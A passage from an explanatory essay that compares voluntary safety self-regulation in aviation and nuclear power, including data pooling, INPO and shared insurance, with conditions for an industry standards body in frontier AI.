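Self-regulation has a better record in some other industries. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry groups were key to making aviation and nuclear power safer, and that similar groups could help with AI.

A series of airline accidents in the United States between 1994 and 1996 made people question whether a good accident record proved that flying was safe. According to MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by working with the industry in a new way. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team brought together airlines, manufacturers, pilots, air traffic controllers and the FAA. According to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, this let each group see how a change in one part of the system might cause trouble in another.

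MITRE (2021) reports that voluntary aviation safety programmes contributed to an 83% reduction in the risk of death on domestic flights. But it also credits regulations, newer aircraft and better air traffic management, and there is no comparison group to show how much the voluntary programmes added.

Airlines also voluntarily pool data about flights where something nearly went wrong, so an airline can learn from a competitor's mistake before anyone dies. Restrictions on how others can use the data help keep airlines willing to share it. Since 2012 the government's accident investigators have been able to request summaries case by case, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*.

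In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford draws a further lesson from early aviation, where airlines first adopted safety practices through their own associations and governments later based rules on them. On this view, a voluntary standard can be worthwhile even if many firms ignore it, because it shows lawmakers which rules are workable.

In 1979 a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear operators responded the same year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member.

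Nuclear operators had a financial reason to care about one another's safety. Reddy describes how the Price-Anderson Act made each operator buy as much private insurance as it could, which led insurers to form a pool. If a major accident cost more than the insurance covered, every operator had to help pay the difference. With 100 reactors sharing the cost equally, an extra $10 billion of damage at one would cost the owner of each reactor $100 million.

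Insurance alone wasn't enough, because Congress had added the shared payments in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also suspend or revoke operators' licences. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. Pressure from other operators, through INPO, worked much better once the regulator had closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant privately for years without fixing the problem, but during the shutdown it took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

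### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI?

| What helped | Aviation and nuclear power | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator can stop unsafe operators | Yes, through certificates and licences | Partly: the US government has blocked models, but without a published safety standard |
| Companies suffer from one another's accidents | Yes, through frightened passengers or shared insurance payments | Partly: an accident could bring new laws, but developers do not share the bill |
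| Companies share data on near misses | Yes, with rules to protect it | A little: some have promised to share warnings |
| Experts agree on what a failure is | Mostly | Only for some risks |
| All the main companies take part | Yes, within the United States | No |

Frontier AI does not fully meet any of the conditions. Shared data may be the easiest to add, since developers could report near misses to a trusted body without revealing how their models work. Like airlines, they would need confidence that competitors and lawyers could not use the reports against them.

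A shared insurance scheme, such as the mutual described earlier, would be harder to agree on in AI than in nuclear power, but it could have a stronger effect. If six developers split the same $10 billion equally, each would pay about $1.7 billion. But the most careful developer might refuse to join if it expected to pay for a careless rival's accidents.

Competition is another obstacle. In 1979 most American nuclear operators were utilities with their own territories, so one could help another without losing customers. AI developers compete directly, and Mitch and colleagues warn that they may see security as a burden that slows them down. Airlines also compete, but one airline's crash can hurt the others by frightening passengers away from flying altogether. A serious AI accident might give developers the same sense of shared danger, but a voluntary scheme that works only after a disaster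 would do little to prevent the first one.

OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create their own standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American brokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* had argued in July that such a body's success would depend on how its founders designed it.

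The most important choice in designing an AI standards body is whether developers can decline to join. FINRA can discipline brokers because the law generally requires firms that deal with the public to join, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. An AI body with the same legal backing could fine a careless developer or bar it from the market. Without that backing, it could not enforce its standards, just as NERC could not before 2005.
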